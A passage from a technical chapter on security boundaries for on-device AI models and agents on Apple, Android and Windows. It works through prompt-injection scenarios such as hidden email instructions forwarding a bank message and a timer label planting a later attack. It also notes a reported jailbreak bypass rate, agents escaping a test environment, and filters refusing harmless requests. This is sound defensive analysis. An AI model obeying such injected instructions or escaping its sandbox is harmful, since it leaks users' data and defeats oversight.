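If a phone processes prompts at 500 tokens a second, the reply to a 1,000-token document should take two seconds to begin. If an app sends the document and the reply begins almost at once, another app has probably already sent the same document. An attacker who knows most of a message, such as a standard letter from a clinic, could try different endings and time each reply.

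Separate caches for each app prevent one app from learning about another this way. Separate sessions, which Chromium uses to keep callers' contexts apart, are not enough if the sessions share one cache. Separate caches do repeat work and use more memory. With ten apps and a shared 500-token set of instructions, the phone in this example would process the instructions ten times, taking ten seconds instead of one. The service can avoid most of this by sharing only the cache for instructions it supplies itself, which contain no private data, and caching everything else per app.

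### A process or a virtual machine

All processes on a computer use the same kernel, so a bug in the GPU driver can give an attacker control of everything. A *virtual machine* (VM) runs its own kernel on top of a *hypervisor*, a smaller layer that divides up the hardware. An attacker who breaks the kernel inside the VM still has to break the hypervisor to reach the rest of the computer.

That advantage depends on how the VM uses the GPU. The hypervisor can give the VM the whole GPU, as GIFT does, but on a phone the GPU also has to draw the screen. NVIDIA can also divide some GPUs among VMs, each with its own driver, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that this is unavailable on Arm systems. On the GH200, customers therefore get containers, which share one kernel driver. A VM also does not clear the GPU's memory. AMD lists separate LeftoverLocals fixes for leaks between VMs on some data-centre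 chips, which suggests that the VM boundary alone did not stop them.

Neither a process nor an ordinary VM protects the model from the system underneath it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who has compromised a phone's kernel to steal the model's weights or the user's data. Arm's TrustZone guards against this with a secure area that the normal kernel cannot read, but moving the NPU in and out of that area is slow. *TZ-LLM* reports 32 milliseconds per switch on one chip, which is more than half the time each token takes at 20 tokens a second. It avoids most of this delay by leaving scheduling to the normal driver and keeping only a small driver in the secure area.

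An isolated process with a filtered driver is a reasonable choice for an engine that only turns text into text, since a phone may not have enough memory for a second operating system. The case for a VM is stronger for an agent that can run its own code, because that code can try any system call the kernel offers. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its agents had got out of a test environment, so designers should expect the model itself to probe the boundary. The agent's VM doesn't need a GPU for the model, because programs in the VM can send prompts to an inference process outside it and receive text in return. This keeps the agent's code away from the GPU driver.

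## Apple's system model and the checks on App Intents

An app on an iPhone or Mac can use Apple's language model through the *Foundation Models framework*, a library Apple introduced in 2025. The app sends text to a process outside the app and reads the reply. The model can also call functions inside the app, and in June 2026 Apple published detailed advice on how developers should check those calls. Siri can call functions in apps by a separate route, where the operating system does part of the checking.

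### How an app reaches the model

The developer's code creates a *session*, chooses a model for it and passes a prompt to a function called respond. The session keeps a *transcript* of the instructions, prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results. The standard model comes with the operating system. Users can switch it off along with the rest of Apple Intelligence (Apple's name for its AI features), and some older phones cannot run the model, so an app has to check that it is available, as an Apple designer explains in *Foundation Models as part of OS*, a thread on Apple's developer forum.

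Apple describes the process boundary most plainly in a reply to a question about memory. In *Using FoundationModels framework in Extensions*, Chen explains on Apple's behalf that the system does not load its own model into the app's memory, so the model does not count towards the app's memory limit. Chen adds that some *extensions*, small add-on programs that an app supplies to the system, are not allowed to use XPC, Apple's IPC mechanism, for privacy reasons, and therefore cannot use a model through the framework. The ban fits Lampson's account of confinement, since a model service is another program to which an extension could pass private text.

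Apple also decides when the model runs. In *On Performance & Backgrounding*, an Apple engineer explains that the operating system manages requests according to conditions such as heat, and that no entitlement or API lets an app influence this. Gubarenko's *iOS 26*, a collection of answers that Apple staff gave to developers, reports that the 2025 model took up about 1.2 gigabytes of memory and that the system unloaded it when memory ran short.

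An app can request free text or a value of a type that the developer has declared. If the app requests a declared type, the system restricts the output to that format as the model generates it, much like Chromium's response constraint. A developer can also list the permitted values, such as "yes" and "no". Gubarenko reports that if a reply still doesn't fit, the app gets a partial result or an error when decoding it. A mail app that only needs one of four labels can therefore accept just a label, which carries at most two bits of information, instead of a paragraph of text.

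### What developers' logs add

Chen places the model outside the app but does not name the process that runs it. The names come from error logs that developers have posted in Apple's *Foundation Models* forum. The logs suggest this path:

1. A *daemon*, or background program, called modelmanagerd receives the request.
2. It looks up the model in a catalogue and finds an *inference provider* that can run it.
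3. For the on-device model, the provider appears to be a service called TGOnDeviceInferenceProviderService, which logs errors in token generation.
4. For Apple's cloud model, another daemon, privatecloudcomputed, handles the request and applies rate limits.

This is an inference from process names and the order of log entries, and Apple could change the arrangement in any update. The logs also don't show what rights each process has, so a process name is less informative than Android's isolatedProcess flag.

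One developer's report suggests that an app with no rights over Siri can still stop Siri's AI features from working by using up an allowance that both share. The developer reached the cloud model's rate limit while testing three apps and found that those features stopped working until the limit reset. Another developer logged a refusal that cited a limit of 320 requests in 86,400 seconds, or one day. A different cloud request succeeded two seconds later, so that limit may cover only certain kinds of request. Both accounts are the developers' own readings of their logs.

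### Tools run inside the app

A *tool* in this framework is code in the app with a name, a description and a declared list of arguments. The framework sends the description to the model, then runs much the same loop as an OpenClaw-style agent, except that each tool call runs code in the app.

In a sample from Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), a tool directly changes a variable that controls the app's mode. It can do this because it runs in the app's own process. The app must therefore hold the rights its tools need. For example, a developer kit described in Apple's forum has tools that can read the calendar, the address book and the user's location, and for each of these the developer has to give the app itself an *entitlement*, a right recorded in its code signature. Without the network entitlement, the tools' connections hang.

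The model's process therefore needs no access to the calendar. The app has that access and acts on arguments the model chose, so a mail app with a forwarding tool could still leak the bank's message. But the mail app's developer has to write each tool and can leave out the one that forwards mail, whereas OpenClaw comes with a shell.

An app can also change its tools partway through a task. Apple's *Composing dynamic sessions with instructions and profiles* explains that the framework can re-evaluate the list of tools before every request to the model, and advises developers to include only those the task needs. The mail app could leave out the sending tool while the model reads a stranger's email, then add it when the user taps "Reply".

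That protection depends on what switches the mode. In Apple's sample, the model itself calls a tool that switches the app to a mode with different tools. This is harmless in a craft app that moves from describing a photo to suggesting projects. In the mail app, a hidden instruction could make the model switch to the mode with the sending tool and then use it, so the app's own code should change the mode when the user taps.

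### The boundary held, but the output did not

In April 2026, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, from the cybersecurity organisation RSAC, reported that its researchers had bypassed Apple's filters and the on-device model's safeguards in 76% of tests with 100 random prompts. Apple addressed the weakness in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

The researchers used the same API as any app and got it to return text of their choosing. They did not break out of the model's process or obtain its weights. RSAC warns that an attacker could have manipulated whatever data and functions the affected app could reach, such as health records in a fitness app. The tests measured the model's output, not theft, and the harm in a real case would have depended on the app. An app that only displayed the reply would have shown a false or offensive sentence, while an app with a tool for sharing health records could have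 sent them to someone.

RSAC had seen no sign that attackers were using the weakness. Its estimate that 100,000 to 1 million people used vulnerable apps is rough, because RSAC calculated it from the number of App Store reviews and an assumed share of customers who write one.

Apple's filters also block harmless requests. Developers on Apple's forum report refusals to summarise mainstream political news and to explain what Elton John's "Tiny Dancer" is about. A request about another song failed, but the same wording worked 52 seconds later. Apple can presumably reduce both kinds of error, but a filter for harmful text, like AICore's, would not flag a call to the forwarding tool.

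### What cloud and third-party models change

At first the framework gave apps only Apple's on-device model. In June 2026 Apple added its larger model on Private Cloud Compute and opened the framework to nearly any other model. Developers can run their own local models through Core AI or MLX, two Apple libraries, or use server models such as Claude and Gemini through packages from Anthropic and Google. Switching takes a line or two of code, because the app uses the same session API for all of them. The boundary around the model, however, differs:

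| Model | Where it runs | What this means for the app |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | A system process outside the app | The app handles only prompts, replies and tool calls |
| Apple's cloud model | Private Cloud Compute | The prompt leaves the device; the app needs an entitlement |
| A local model supplied by the developer | On the device, in the app's memory | The app has no process boundary between the model's data and its own |
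| Claude, Gemini or another server model | The provider's servers | The prompt leaves the device for another company, and the developer usually handles sign-in and billing |

Apple's *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026) describes how to add a new model to the framework. The provider writes an *executor*, which the developer adds to the app as part of a package. The executor loads the weights or connects to a server, translates the transcript into the model's format, and streams the reply to the session.

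Chen confirms that the weights of a developer's own local model go into the app's memory. If the inference engine runs there too, an attacker who exploits a bug in it gets all the app's rights, which in a mail app include access to the mailbox. Apple's own model avoids this by running outside the app's process. Using a local model instead makes prompt injection no harder or easier to contain, because the tools run in the app with either model.

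In the forum thread *Foundation Models framework*, a developer asked whether requests to a server model pass through Private Cloud Compute or go straight to the provider, and whether Siri could use a third-party model for actions on the device. An Apple engineer answered only with a link to the session on providers. In that session, the package opens its own connection and manages its own credentials, so requests, including the user's text, presumably go straight to the provider. The session presents these packages only as models for an app's own sessions, so it doesn't answer the question about Siri.

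A task can also involve several models. In Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), an engineer describes two ways to combine them. With a *baton pass*, the next model receives the whole transcript and finishes the job. With *phone a friend*, the first model calls the other one like a tool, in a temporary session that contains only one question, and then writes the final answer. The engineer recommends phone a friend when the other model has weaker privacy guarantees.

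That keeps the earlier conversation from the provider unless the question repeats it. The first model writes the question, so if it has just read the stranger's email, a hidden instruction there could lead it to include the user's bank balance. The app needs to inspect the question before it leaves the device, or build it from fixed wording.

### Data poisoning, action poisoning and the lethal trifecta

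Apple's *Secure your app*, a session from its June 2026 developer conference, uses an imaginary social network for tea drinkers, Loose Leaf, as its example. A new feature uses an agent to organise tea parties. The agent reads the user's calendar to find a date, chooses guests and teas from friends' profiles, and orders the tea. Anyone can get text to the agent by sending the user a calendar invitation.

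Apple distinguishes two effects of an injected instruction. In *data poisoning*, the attacker changes the arguments of an action that the user wanted. For example, the user asks the agent to message her mother, but the message goes to the attacker. In *action poisoning*, the attacker changes which action runs. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, but the agent opens a URL that sends the email's text to the attacker's server.

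The forwarded bank message is an example of action poisoning because the user asked only for a summary. Banning tools during summaries would stop it. If the user had instead asked to forward the message to her accountant, and the hidden line had replaced the accountant's address, forwarding would be the correct action but the address would be wrong. A rule about which tools may run would allow this, so the app would have to check the address.

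Apple uses Willison's lethal trifecta to judge how exposed an app is. To steal data, an attacker needs untrusted content to carry instructions, private data to steal, and an outside channel to receive it. All three are common in a useful assistant, but removing any one stops the theft. Willison had already applied this reasoning in March 2025 to the personalised Siri that Apple had delayed, calling private data, tools and malicious instructions the worst possible combination.

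Apple broadens the last element of the trifecta from outside communication to any action with a side effect. This covers an attacker who wants to delete the user's photos or unlock a door. With this change, an attacker does not always need all three elements, because untrusted content and a delete function are enough to destroy data without reading it. Keeping private data out of the prompt therefore protects against theft but not deletion.

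For Loose Leaf, Apple first lists what goes into the prompt: the developer's instructions, the user's request, past orders, saved recipes, the calendar and a feed of friends' posts. It treats the calendar and the feed as untrusted because outsiders can write to them. Saved recipes may belong in that group too, because Loose Leaf lets friends send one another recipes, and one that the user received and saved could contain a stranger's text.

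Apple then considers what each of the agent's actions could do:

| Action | Risk |
|---|---|
| Order tea | The user loses money |
| Post to the public feed and fetch new posts | The post reveals private information |
| Set a brewing timer | The timer's label stores instructions for a later attack |
| Delete a photo | The user loses the photo, especially if the app has no undo function |

The feed tool is the most dangerous for the user's privacy because it both publishes text and brings other people's posts into the transcript. If the user's calendar is in the same transcript, the tool completes the trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A developer could split it into a reading tool and a posting tool, and offer the posting tool only when the user has asked to post.

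Apple recommends *deterministic* measures as the baseline because developers can audit them and reason about what they guarantee. These are checks that ordinary code applies the same way every time. *Probabilistic* measures, such as telling the model which text to distrust, can further reduce successful attacks. Many defences have elements of both. Code can reliably show a confirmation prompt, but the user may not read it. Code can also replace every telephone number it finds with a placeholder, but it may miss a number written out in words.

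### Checks that the developer writes

The framework provides two places to put such checks in an app's own agent. One is .onToolCall, a function that the developer attaches to a session. The framework runs it after the model produces a tool call and before the tool starts. The tool then runs unless the function throws an error, which is how Swift code reports a failure.

In Apple's example, if the requested tool is the one that orders tea, the function asks the user to confirm and throws an error if she declines. The check is in one place and covers every tool in the session. Gemini CLI's restriction, by contrast, covered its file tool but not the shell.

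According to Apple's documentation, the error returns to the app's original call to `respond`, and the app's code then either stops or tries again. Developers can also nest one group of settings inside another, and the framework runs the `.onToolCall` functions of both. A developer can therefore put a general rule in the outer group, and a setting for a particular task will add to it instead of replacing it.

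The demonstration code would need more work in a real app. It lets every tool except the tea order run without confirmation, including the feed tool, which Apple had just pointed out can leak data. A safer version would list the tools that may run freely and stop all others, so that tools added later would not run freely by default. The sample's confirmation function also receives no details of the order. If its prompt read only "Order tea?", a user who wanted two boxes would approve an order for 200. To catch data poisoning, the prompt has to show the quantity and price that the tool will use.

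Apple guarantees that .onToolCall runs before every tool, which meets one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, and a developer can keep the function short enough to examine. It is weaker against tampering because it runs in the same process as the rest of the app. An attacker who exploits a bug elsewhere in the app could bypass it, but one who controls only the model's output could not.

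Some leaks involve no tool call for the function to check, such as one through an image link in a displayed summary. Apple also allows the provider of a server model to run tools such as web search on its own server and return only the answer, with no trace of the tool in the transcript. The app cannot detect or block such a search, and the search terms could contain information from the prompt.

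The other checkpoint, `.historyTransform`, works on the model's input. The framework runs it before every request to the model, including each round of the agent's loop, and it returns a modified copy of the transcript. Apple uses it for *spotlighting*, which puts tags around text from the public feed to mark it as untrusted. Apple also uses it for *redaction*, which replaces sensitive details with a placeholder so the model never receives them and cannot leak them.

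Apple describes spotlighting as probabilistic, because an attacker may find wording that cancels its effect. For example, an attacker could include the closing tag in a post so that the text after it appears to be outside the untrusted part. The function can remove such tags from the post first, but the model may still follow instructions in text correctly marked as untrusted.

Redaction gives a stronger guarantee for any detail it catches, but only for the current request. The session keeps the original transcript, so the next request will contain the sensitive details unless the function removes them again. In an example from Apple's documentation, a small on-device model gets a shortened history, while a server model with a larger context window gets all of it. If the developer attaches redaction only to the on-device model's settings, switching to the server model sends the unredacted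 text to the server. Apple advises removing private information before switching to a model with weaker privacy protection.

An app also has to handle each source of text separately. Apple's sample marks only what the feed tool returns, so a calendar invitation that the app had put in the original prompt would go unmarked, even though Apple lists the calendar as untrusted.

The framework controls when these functions run, but the app's developer has to write the code inside them. If the developer doesn't, the framework runs the model's requested tools without asking the user.

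### Checks that the system applies to Siri's actions

An *App Intent* is an action that an app offers to the operating system for use in Siri, Spotlight search or Shortcuts, Apple's automation app. Android's AppFunctions have a similar role. Siri's model can call an intent as a tool if the intent adopts a *schema*, Apple's standard definition of a type of action, such as deleting photos. Siri now draws on personal information, the contents of the screen and actions in apps, according to MacStories, a website that covers Apple products. It can therefore combine all the elements of the trifecta.

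Siri's loop belongs to the system, so Apple checks the calls there. Apple describes the process as follows:

1. Siri's model chooses an intent and its arguments.
2. Before the intent runs, the system looks up its *risk metadata*, a record of the side effects that this type of action can have.
3. A risk evaluation component combines the metadata with the *dynamic system state*, meaning the circumstances at that moment.
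4. If the component judges the risk to be high, Siri asks the user to confirm.
5. If the user declines, the system never calls the intent. If she agrees, or if the risk is low, the intent runs.

The metadata comes with the schema, so app developers don't have to classify their own actions, which they could easily forget to do or do too leniently. An intent that adopts the schema for deleting photos, for example, automatically counts as destructive. Apple also regards actions as riskier if they can send data out or change content that other people share.

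It has a weakness, though, because the schema describes a type of action but the app's own code carries it out. If an app's timer intent also posted a message to a group chat, metadata based on the timer schema would not reflect that, and only the developer would know to add a further check.

Developers also cannot predict exactly when the system will ask for confirmation. Apple promises only that it is more likely to ask about high-risk actions. Apple calls the metadata internal, and the session does not give the threshold for high risk, list what counts as system state, or explain whether ordinary code or another model does the evaluation. Whether it is code or a model would affect how far anyone could verify the evaluation, as with the critic in Chrome. The developer of an app that makes large payments might reasonably add her own confirmation and accept that some users will have to confirm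 twice.

People can talk to Siri without unlocking the phone, so someone who picks up another person's phone could try to delete photos or have messages read aloud. Each intent has an *authentication policy*, which can require the user to unlock the device before the action runs. An intent that adopts a schema gets that schema's default policy. The developer can choose a stricter policy, but the app won't build with a weaker one, and Apple's tools report the minimum that the schema allows. For a custom intent without a schema, the developer sets the policy.

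The lock-screen rule does not depend on the judgment of a model or a tired user. However, it does little against prompt injection, because a person who asks Siri to summarise an email has usually already unlocked the phone.

### How a timer can carry an attack

Setting a timer looks like an action that never needs confirmation. The schema for creating timers, however, has an optional text field for a label, and Siri's model fills it in. Apple uses this to show why the type of action alone does not determine its risk. Suppose a friend's account has been hijacked and the attacker sends the user a tea recipe from it:

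1. The user asks Siri to read the recipe and set a timer for the brewing time. The recipe contains a hidden instruction about what to write in the label.
2. Siri creates a four-minute timer, as the user wanted, but the label tells the model to forward the latest message from her bank. This is data poisoning, and so far it has done no harm.
3. Later, she asks Siri which timers she has. The app returns the list, and the attacker's label enters a new conversation that contains no recipe and no message from the friend.
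4. If the model follows the label, it calls an intent that sends the bank's message to the attacker.

A system that judged each request separately could miss this, because the first request only sets a timer and the second begins with an innocent question about the user's own data. OpenClaw's memory files create the same problem. In both cases, once a program has stored the text, nothing links it to the stranger who wrote it.

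Apple concludes that the system cannot always skip confirmation for timers and should decide based on the dynamic state. For instance, if Siri has just read a message from someone else, the system could ask for confirmation before it creates a timer with a label. That prompt would help only if it displayed the whole label. The system has another chance to ask in step 4, where sending a message is riskier and more likely to lead to a confirmation.

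The app's developer can also make the label less useful to an attacker. ASCII has 95 printable characters, so a free-form label of 200 characters can carry about 1,300 bits, enough for an instruction and an email address. Loose Leaf needs the label only to show which tea is brewing. If the app accepts the names of 16 teas and discards anything else, the label carries four bits, and an attacker can use it only to show the user the wrong tea name.

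## Android's AppFunctions and Computer Control

An assistant on Android can act on other apps in two ways. Through *AppFunctions*, it calls functions that an app's developer has declared, such as "create note", much as Siri calls an App Intent. Through *Computer Control*, it opens the app on a hidden screen, looks at screenshots and taps as a person would. In *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, Google tells developers that they are in control with AppFunctions, and that the phone's preloaded assistant is in control with Computer Control. The method also determines how much information the operating system can have about an action before it happens.

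### Saving a note through AppFunctions

Suppose the user is reading the stranger's email, which contains a hidden instruction, and tells her assistant, Gemini, "Save this to my notes." Her notes app has functions to create, edit and list notes, like a sample app in Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*. Under Chromium's rule, developers must assume the worst case, in which the attacker who wrote the email controls everything the model writes.

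Gemini finds the functions in an index that Android builds from apps' declarations. The model then selects a function and supplies its arguments. *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, the AOSP chapter that also covers the isolated inference process, traces the rest of the call through Android's source code:

1. Gemini sends system_server a request that specifies the target app, the function and the arguments. system_server gets the caller's user ID from Binder and checks that the package name in the request matches it. The attacker can't make the request appear to come from another app, but he has no need to, because Gemini already has the rights he wants.
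2. On a phone managed by an employer, system_server checks whether company policy allows the call. The attacker can't change the policy.
3. system_server checks that Gemini holds the permission EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS, which Android grants only to authorised system assistants. The attacker can't obtain it for an app of his own this way.
4. The *agent allowlist* specifies which apps may act as agents. Google can update it from its servers, and a developer can add entries from a connected computer. The model's text can't add any.
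5. The *access flags* for each pair of agent and target record whether the user, the system or a debugging tool has granted or denied access. The attacker can't override a denial, but he can redirect the call to any other app that Gemini may already reach.
6. system_server checks that the function is enabled, since an app can switch its functions off. The attacker can choose a different enabled function but can't enable one.
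7. system_server connects to the notes app's service and passes on the function's name and arguments. The service accepts calls only from system_server, so an agent can't skip the earlier checks. The attacker's arguments arrive unchanged.
8. The notes app runs the function and replies. system_server delivers the first reply and ignores any others, in case a faulty app replies twice. The attacker can't add a reply, but text that he has already got into the user's notes can come back inside the real one.
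9. system_server records the call in the *access history*. The attacker can't use the model's text to keep it out.

### What the checks leave open

The attacker can still choose the function and its arguments. The model could edit an existing note instead of creating one, overwriting the user's list of medicines (action poisoning, in Apple's terms). Or it could create the requested note with a fraudster's phone number in it (data poisoning). Both requests pass, because the access flags cover the whole notes app and no step compares the request with what the user asked for.

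Apple's risk evaluation at least considers what type of action an app is about to perform. Android could base a similar check on its predefined schemas, which describe well-known functions. Google's *android.app.appfunctions* lists metadata for these schemas, but the checks described in the AOSP chapter do not use them to judge risk.

The attacker can do more if the assistant can also send messages. Google's *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* says that Google has tested functions for sending messages and starting voice calls with the messaging app KakaoTalk. If Gemini can search a user's mail and send messages for her, a hidden instruction could make it a confused deputy by having it find the bank's message and forward it.

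Declared argument types slightly limit where an instruction can be passed to an app. Google's sample function for creating a task takes a title, a due date and a location. The date can't contain an instruction, but the title and location are ordinary strings. The developer can restrict these strings, as with the label on Apple's timers, and Google recommends testing functions with model-generated inputs. However, an app has to accept almost any text for the body of a note.

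A function's reply is new untrusted input to the model. In one of Google's examples, a user asks for the noodle recipe from Lisa's email and wants its ingredients added to the user's shopping list. An email function returns the content, the model extracts the ingredients, and a second function adds them to the list. If someone has taken over Lisa's account, the recipe can include an instruction that influences the second call. The AOSP chapter describes reply fields for the result, extra values and file access, but none for who wrote the text.

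A function's description can also influence the model. Developers write descriptions in ordinary language and can add guidance on how an agent should use several functions together. A dishonest developer could therefore write a description that steers the agent towards their app. For Gemini, Google limits this risk by requiring developers to register and submit their apps. But Google's *AppFunctionManager* warns that a function's description can change if the app updates between the search and the call.

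An app's reply can give the agent permissions as well as text. For example, if the user asks for a photo, the app can return a link to the file along with permission to open it. According to the AOSP chapter, such permissions typically last until the phone restarts, so the agent may still have access to the photo hours after the task that needed it.

### How much the user has agreed to

The per-pair check may not be active on every phone. *Additional ACL Check in AppFunctionManagerService*, a change to Android's source code by the developer vaibsinghal, puts it behind two feature flags. If either flag is off, system_server uses an older check that covers the agent's permission but not its access to the particular target.

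Even with the check on, callers may get access before anyone asks the user. A newer version of the API, 37.2, lets an app declare that it supports user control. If an app doesn't declare this, Google's documentation says the system gives callers "always allow" access when the app is installed, to keep older apps working. The user can restrict or block that access in the phone's settings, but only if she knows it exists. Google plans to stop honouring the declaration in a future release, presumably because every app will then have to support user control.

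The user's answer to a prompt can cover more than one call. Google's *AppInteractionSession* describes sessions that track her consent, so an agent working on one task doesn't have to ask twice for the same app. This reduces approval fatigue, but it also helps an attacker whose instruction arrives in the app's first reply, because the user has already approved the next call to that app.

If an agent has too much access, the target app can't easily correct this with its own rule. Early versions of AppFunctions gave the app the calling agent's name and signing certificate. Google advised developers to treat all callers alike, and from Android 17 it leaves the name blank and the certificate unknown. A bank's app therefore can't give one assistant more access than another, but it can still protect a payment by showing its own confirmation, whichever agent calls.

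Apps can also call their own functions without the special permission or a grant. *An on-device agent for BikeShare using the ML Kit GenAI agent API* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes a chat agent inside a bicycle-hire app that works this way. The agent runs on Gemini Nano, has three functions for looking up networks and stations, and stops after eight turns. Prompt injection could make it give a wrong answer about bicycles but couldn't make it call another app's functions. This is much like how tools work in Apple's Foundation Models.

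### What the access history records

The history table in the AOSP chapter has seven columns: the agent, the target app, the type of interaction, a link to its context, an identifier that groups related calls, the time, and the duration. The type can be a user's query, a task the user scheduled, or something else.

No column records the function or its arguments, so creating a note and overwriting one would leave nearly identical entries. A user could see that Gemini had contacted her banking app, and when, but not whether it had checked a balance or moved money. If the agent has kept the conversation, the link might lead back to it. The agent also supplies the interaction type with its request, so an entry marked "user query" shows the reason the agent reported for the call.

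Recording the function's name would help an investigator, and for some functions the arguments would help too. But copying every argument in full would make the history a second store of private messages and notes. A compromise would be to record the name and a few chosen fields, such as the amount of a payment but not its description.

### How Computer Control works

AppFunctions can do nothing in an app whose developer has declared no functions. Computer Control doesn't need any. Google's *Android Computer Control* gives the example of ordering a small tea for pickup from the user's favourite café. The task runs as follows:

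1. The assistant requests a *session* for up to six apps. It must come preloaded on the phone and hold the permission ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. Android allows one session at a time.
2. Android asks the user for permission to automate those apps.
3. If she agrees, Android opens the café's app on a *virtual display*, a screen that exists only in software. The assistant takes a screenshot, the model chooses an action, and the assistant sends a tap, a swipe or some text. It then takes another screenshot, and so on until the order is ready.
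4. The assistant can hand the app over to the user, for example to confirm the payment. She can also take over herself.

The display has its own virtual touchscreen and keyboard, and only the session's owner can send input to them. According to the AOSP chapter, the assistant can open only the apps named in the session. It can never automate Android's *permission controller*, which displays prompts such as whether an app may use the camera. Otherwise, the assistant could request a permission and then tap "Allow" itself.

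Google's servers also send phones a list of the apps Gemini is permitted to target, along with each app's signing certificate (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*). A fake app that copies a listed app's name doesn't have the right certificate, so Gemini can't be tricked into using it. On 12 November 2026, the list for the stable version of Android 17 QPR2, an update to Android 17, had 114 apps. A test version had 20 more.

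These lists contain an attack without preventing it. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a menu description that the model reads from a screenshot. If the session includes only the café's app, the agent can't open the user's bank. But it can order 20 teas, or copy her home address into a public review. If the session also includes a messaging app, it can carry information from one app to the other. The user approved the apps, not each action, and the agent works in them with her existing accounts and data. (Windows takes a different approach, with separate accounts for agents.)

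### Why a tap is hard to check

A payment app might have an AppFunction called "pay" that takes an amount, a currency and a recipient. If the model requests a payment of 400 euros, ordinary code can compare the amount with a 50-euro limit and ask the user to confirm. With Computer Control, the equivalent request might be a tap 540 pixels across and 2,100 down. The same tap could pay 4 euros, pay 400 euros or open a map, depending on what is on the screen.

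A screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels has about 2.6 million points, so the tap conveys only roughly 21 bits. That limit offers little protection here, because the app has already prepared the payment and the tap only has to trigger it. Developers could list the effects of the four email labels in advance, but a coordinate can have a different effect on every screen.

A checker could try to work out what a tap would do. Android already provides the assistant with an *accessibility tree*, a structured description of the items on the screen, including their labels and positions. The operating system could use the same tree to find the button under the tap. If the label reads "Pay €400", a simple rule could catch the payment. But the app's developer chooses the label, and it may read only "Continue", with the amount elsewhere on the screen. The screen could also change between the check and the tap,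 so designers would have to prevent it from changing or repeat the check as the tap arrived.

Typed text is only slightly easier for Android to interpret. The AOSP chapter describes a command that inserts text into a field and can also press "Done" or "Send". Android can read the text in that command, but the command doesn't identify the recipient.

The assistant is therefore mainly responsible for stopping before a payment. In its February announcement, Google (2026) described Gemini as "designed to alert users" before sensitive steps such as purchases. When Siddiqui ordered food through the Indian delivery app Zomato, Gemini chose the dish and portion, added them to the basket, and left the payment to him. The feature worked on this ordinary order, but that is little evidence of how it would handle an order screen written to deceive the model. The Computer Control framework cannot identify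 a payment from the tap.

Google also relies on users to supervise. They can follow a task in a live view and take control at any point. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* found instructions in a test version of Google's app to supervise Gemini closely and avoid tasks involving sensitive information. Few people will watch a task they delegated to save time. Based on Android's code, Android Authority also reports that a session started on an unlocked phone can keep its virtual display unlocked after the phone locks, so the agent could continue with the phone in the user's pocket.

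Screenshots also expose more data than a function's reply. A function can return the status of an order without the address, but a screenshot includes whatever is on the screen. According to the text that Android Authority found, trained reviewers may see screenshots if the user has left the "Keep Activity" setting on.

### What Google has shipped

AppFunctions have been part of Android since version 16, but Google still labels them a beta or experimental preview. By February 2026, according to Google's *The Intelligent OS*, Gemini could use them with calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers. In May, Google said that other developers' apps could reach Gemini only through a private preview for trusted testers. In October, Google opened sign-ups for a wider preview, the Connected Apps Platform (Diaz, 2026, *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are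 getting more, too*). Until a developer publishes an app there, only its listed testers can use it with Gemini.

Google's developer pages called Computer Control an "upcoming Android API" in 2026, although Gemini was already using it. "Upcoming" probably refers to wider access for other assistants. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* reports that a test version of Android 16 included the permission for it. According to Siddiqui, Gemini's task automation came to the Galaxy S26 in March with six apps, and later to the Pixel 10.

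| Part | Android version | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to AppFunctions | 16 | Authorised system assistants, including Gemini; other developers' apps join through a preview |
| A dedicated search for functions, and functions that an app registers while running | 17 (API 37) | In the published API |
| Sessions that remember consent, and the setting for user control | API 37.2 | In the published API; apps that have not adopted user control allow access by default |
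| Gemini's task automation through Computer Control | In test versions of 16; Google's list of target apps requires 17 | Selected phones, countries and apps |

Google's *API Diff Specification* (2026), generated on 28 August, lists the session classes as new in 37.2. Google says the same version adds a settings screen where users can see all the agents and manage their access to apps. In November, Google announced that task automation would expand to the UK, India and Japan. Siddiqui found the list of target apps on two older Pixels that didn't offer the feature. Microsoft Outlook was on the list, but Gemini couldn't yet automate it.

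### Named functions against screen control

| | AppFunctions | Computer Control |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only actions that a developer has declared | In principle, most of what a user can do in a permitted app |
| What a check can read | The function's name and arguments | Coordinates, key presses and typed text; labels need a separate lookup |
| Audit trail | A system record of the agent, target and time, but not the function | A list of touches means little without the matching screenshots |
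| Work for the app's developer | Declare, describe, test and maintain each function | None required |

AppFunctions are the better basis for a mediator. Android's current checks don't use a function's arguments to judge risk, but Google could add a rule about payments or deletions without interpreting a picture. The developer can also design a function so that its worst outcome is tolerable. For example, a bank might offer a function that prepares a transfer but require the user to open the app to send it.

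Computer Control is useful because developers have written functions for only some of their apps' features, as Google acknowledges in *The Intelligent OS*. A user ordering tea may reasonably accept the weaker checks if she still makes the payment herself. Accepting them is much harder to justify for an email app, where the model reads strangers' text and presses "Send" on the same screens.

An agent may be able to do things through Computer Control that an app doesn't offer through AppFunctions. A developer may leave out a function that deletes an account, but Computer Control doesn't need the developer to declare anything. If the app is on the target list and the user has approved it, an agent may still find the delete button and tap it. Gemini CLI's file restriction had the same kind of gap. To keep an action away from agents, a developer has to protect the action itself, for instance by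 requiring a fingerprint however the request arrives.

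## Windows agent accounts and connectors

Computer Control on Android works on a hidden screen, but in apps where the user is already signed in. Windows also gives its agents a separate desktop, and goes further by giving each agent its own user account on the PC. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) introduced this design with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that organises files, books tickets and sends emails by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

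A program normally runs with all the rights of the user who starts it, but Windows treats an agent with its own account as a separate user. The PC's owner can share a folder with the agent as she would with another person who uses the PC, and the kernel blocks the agent from accessing most of what she hasn't shared.

### An account, a session and a desktop

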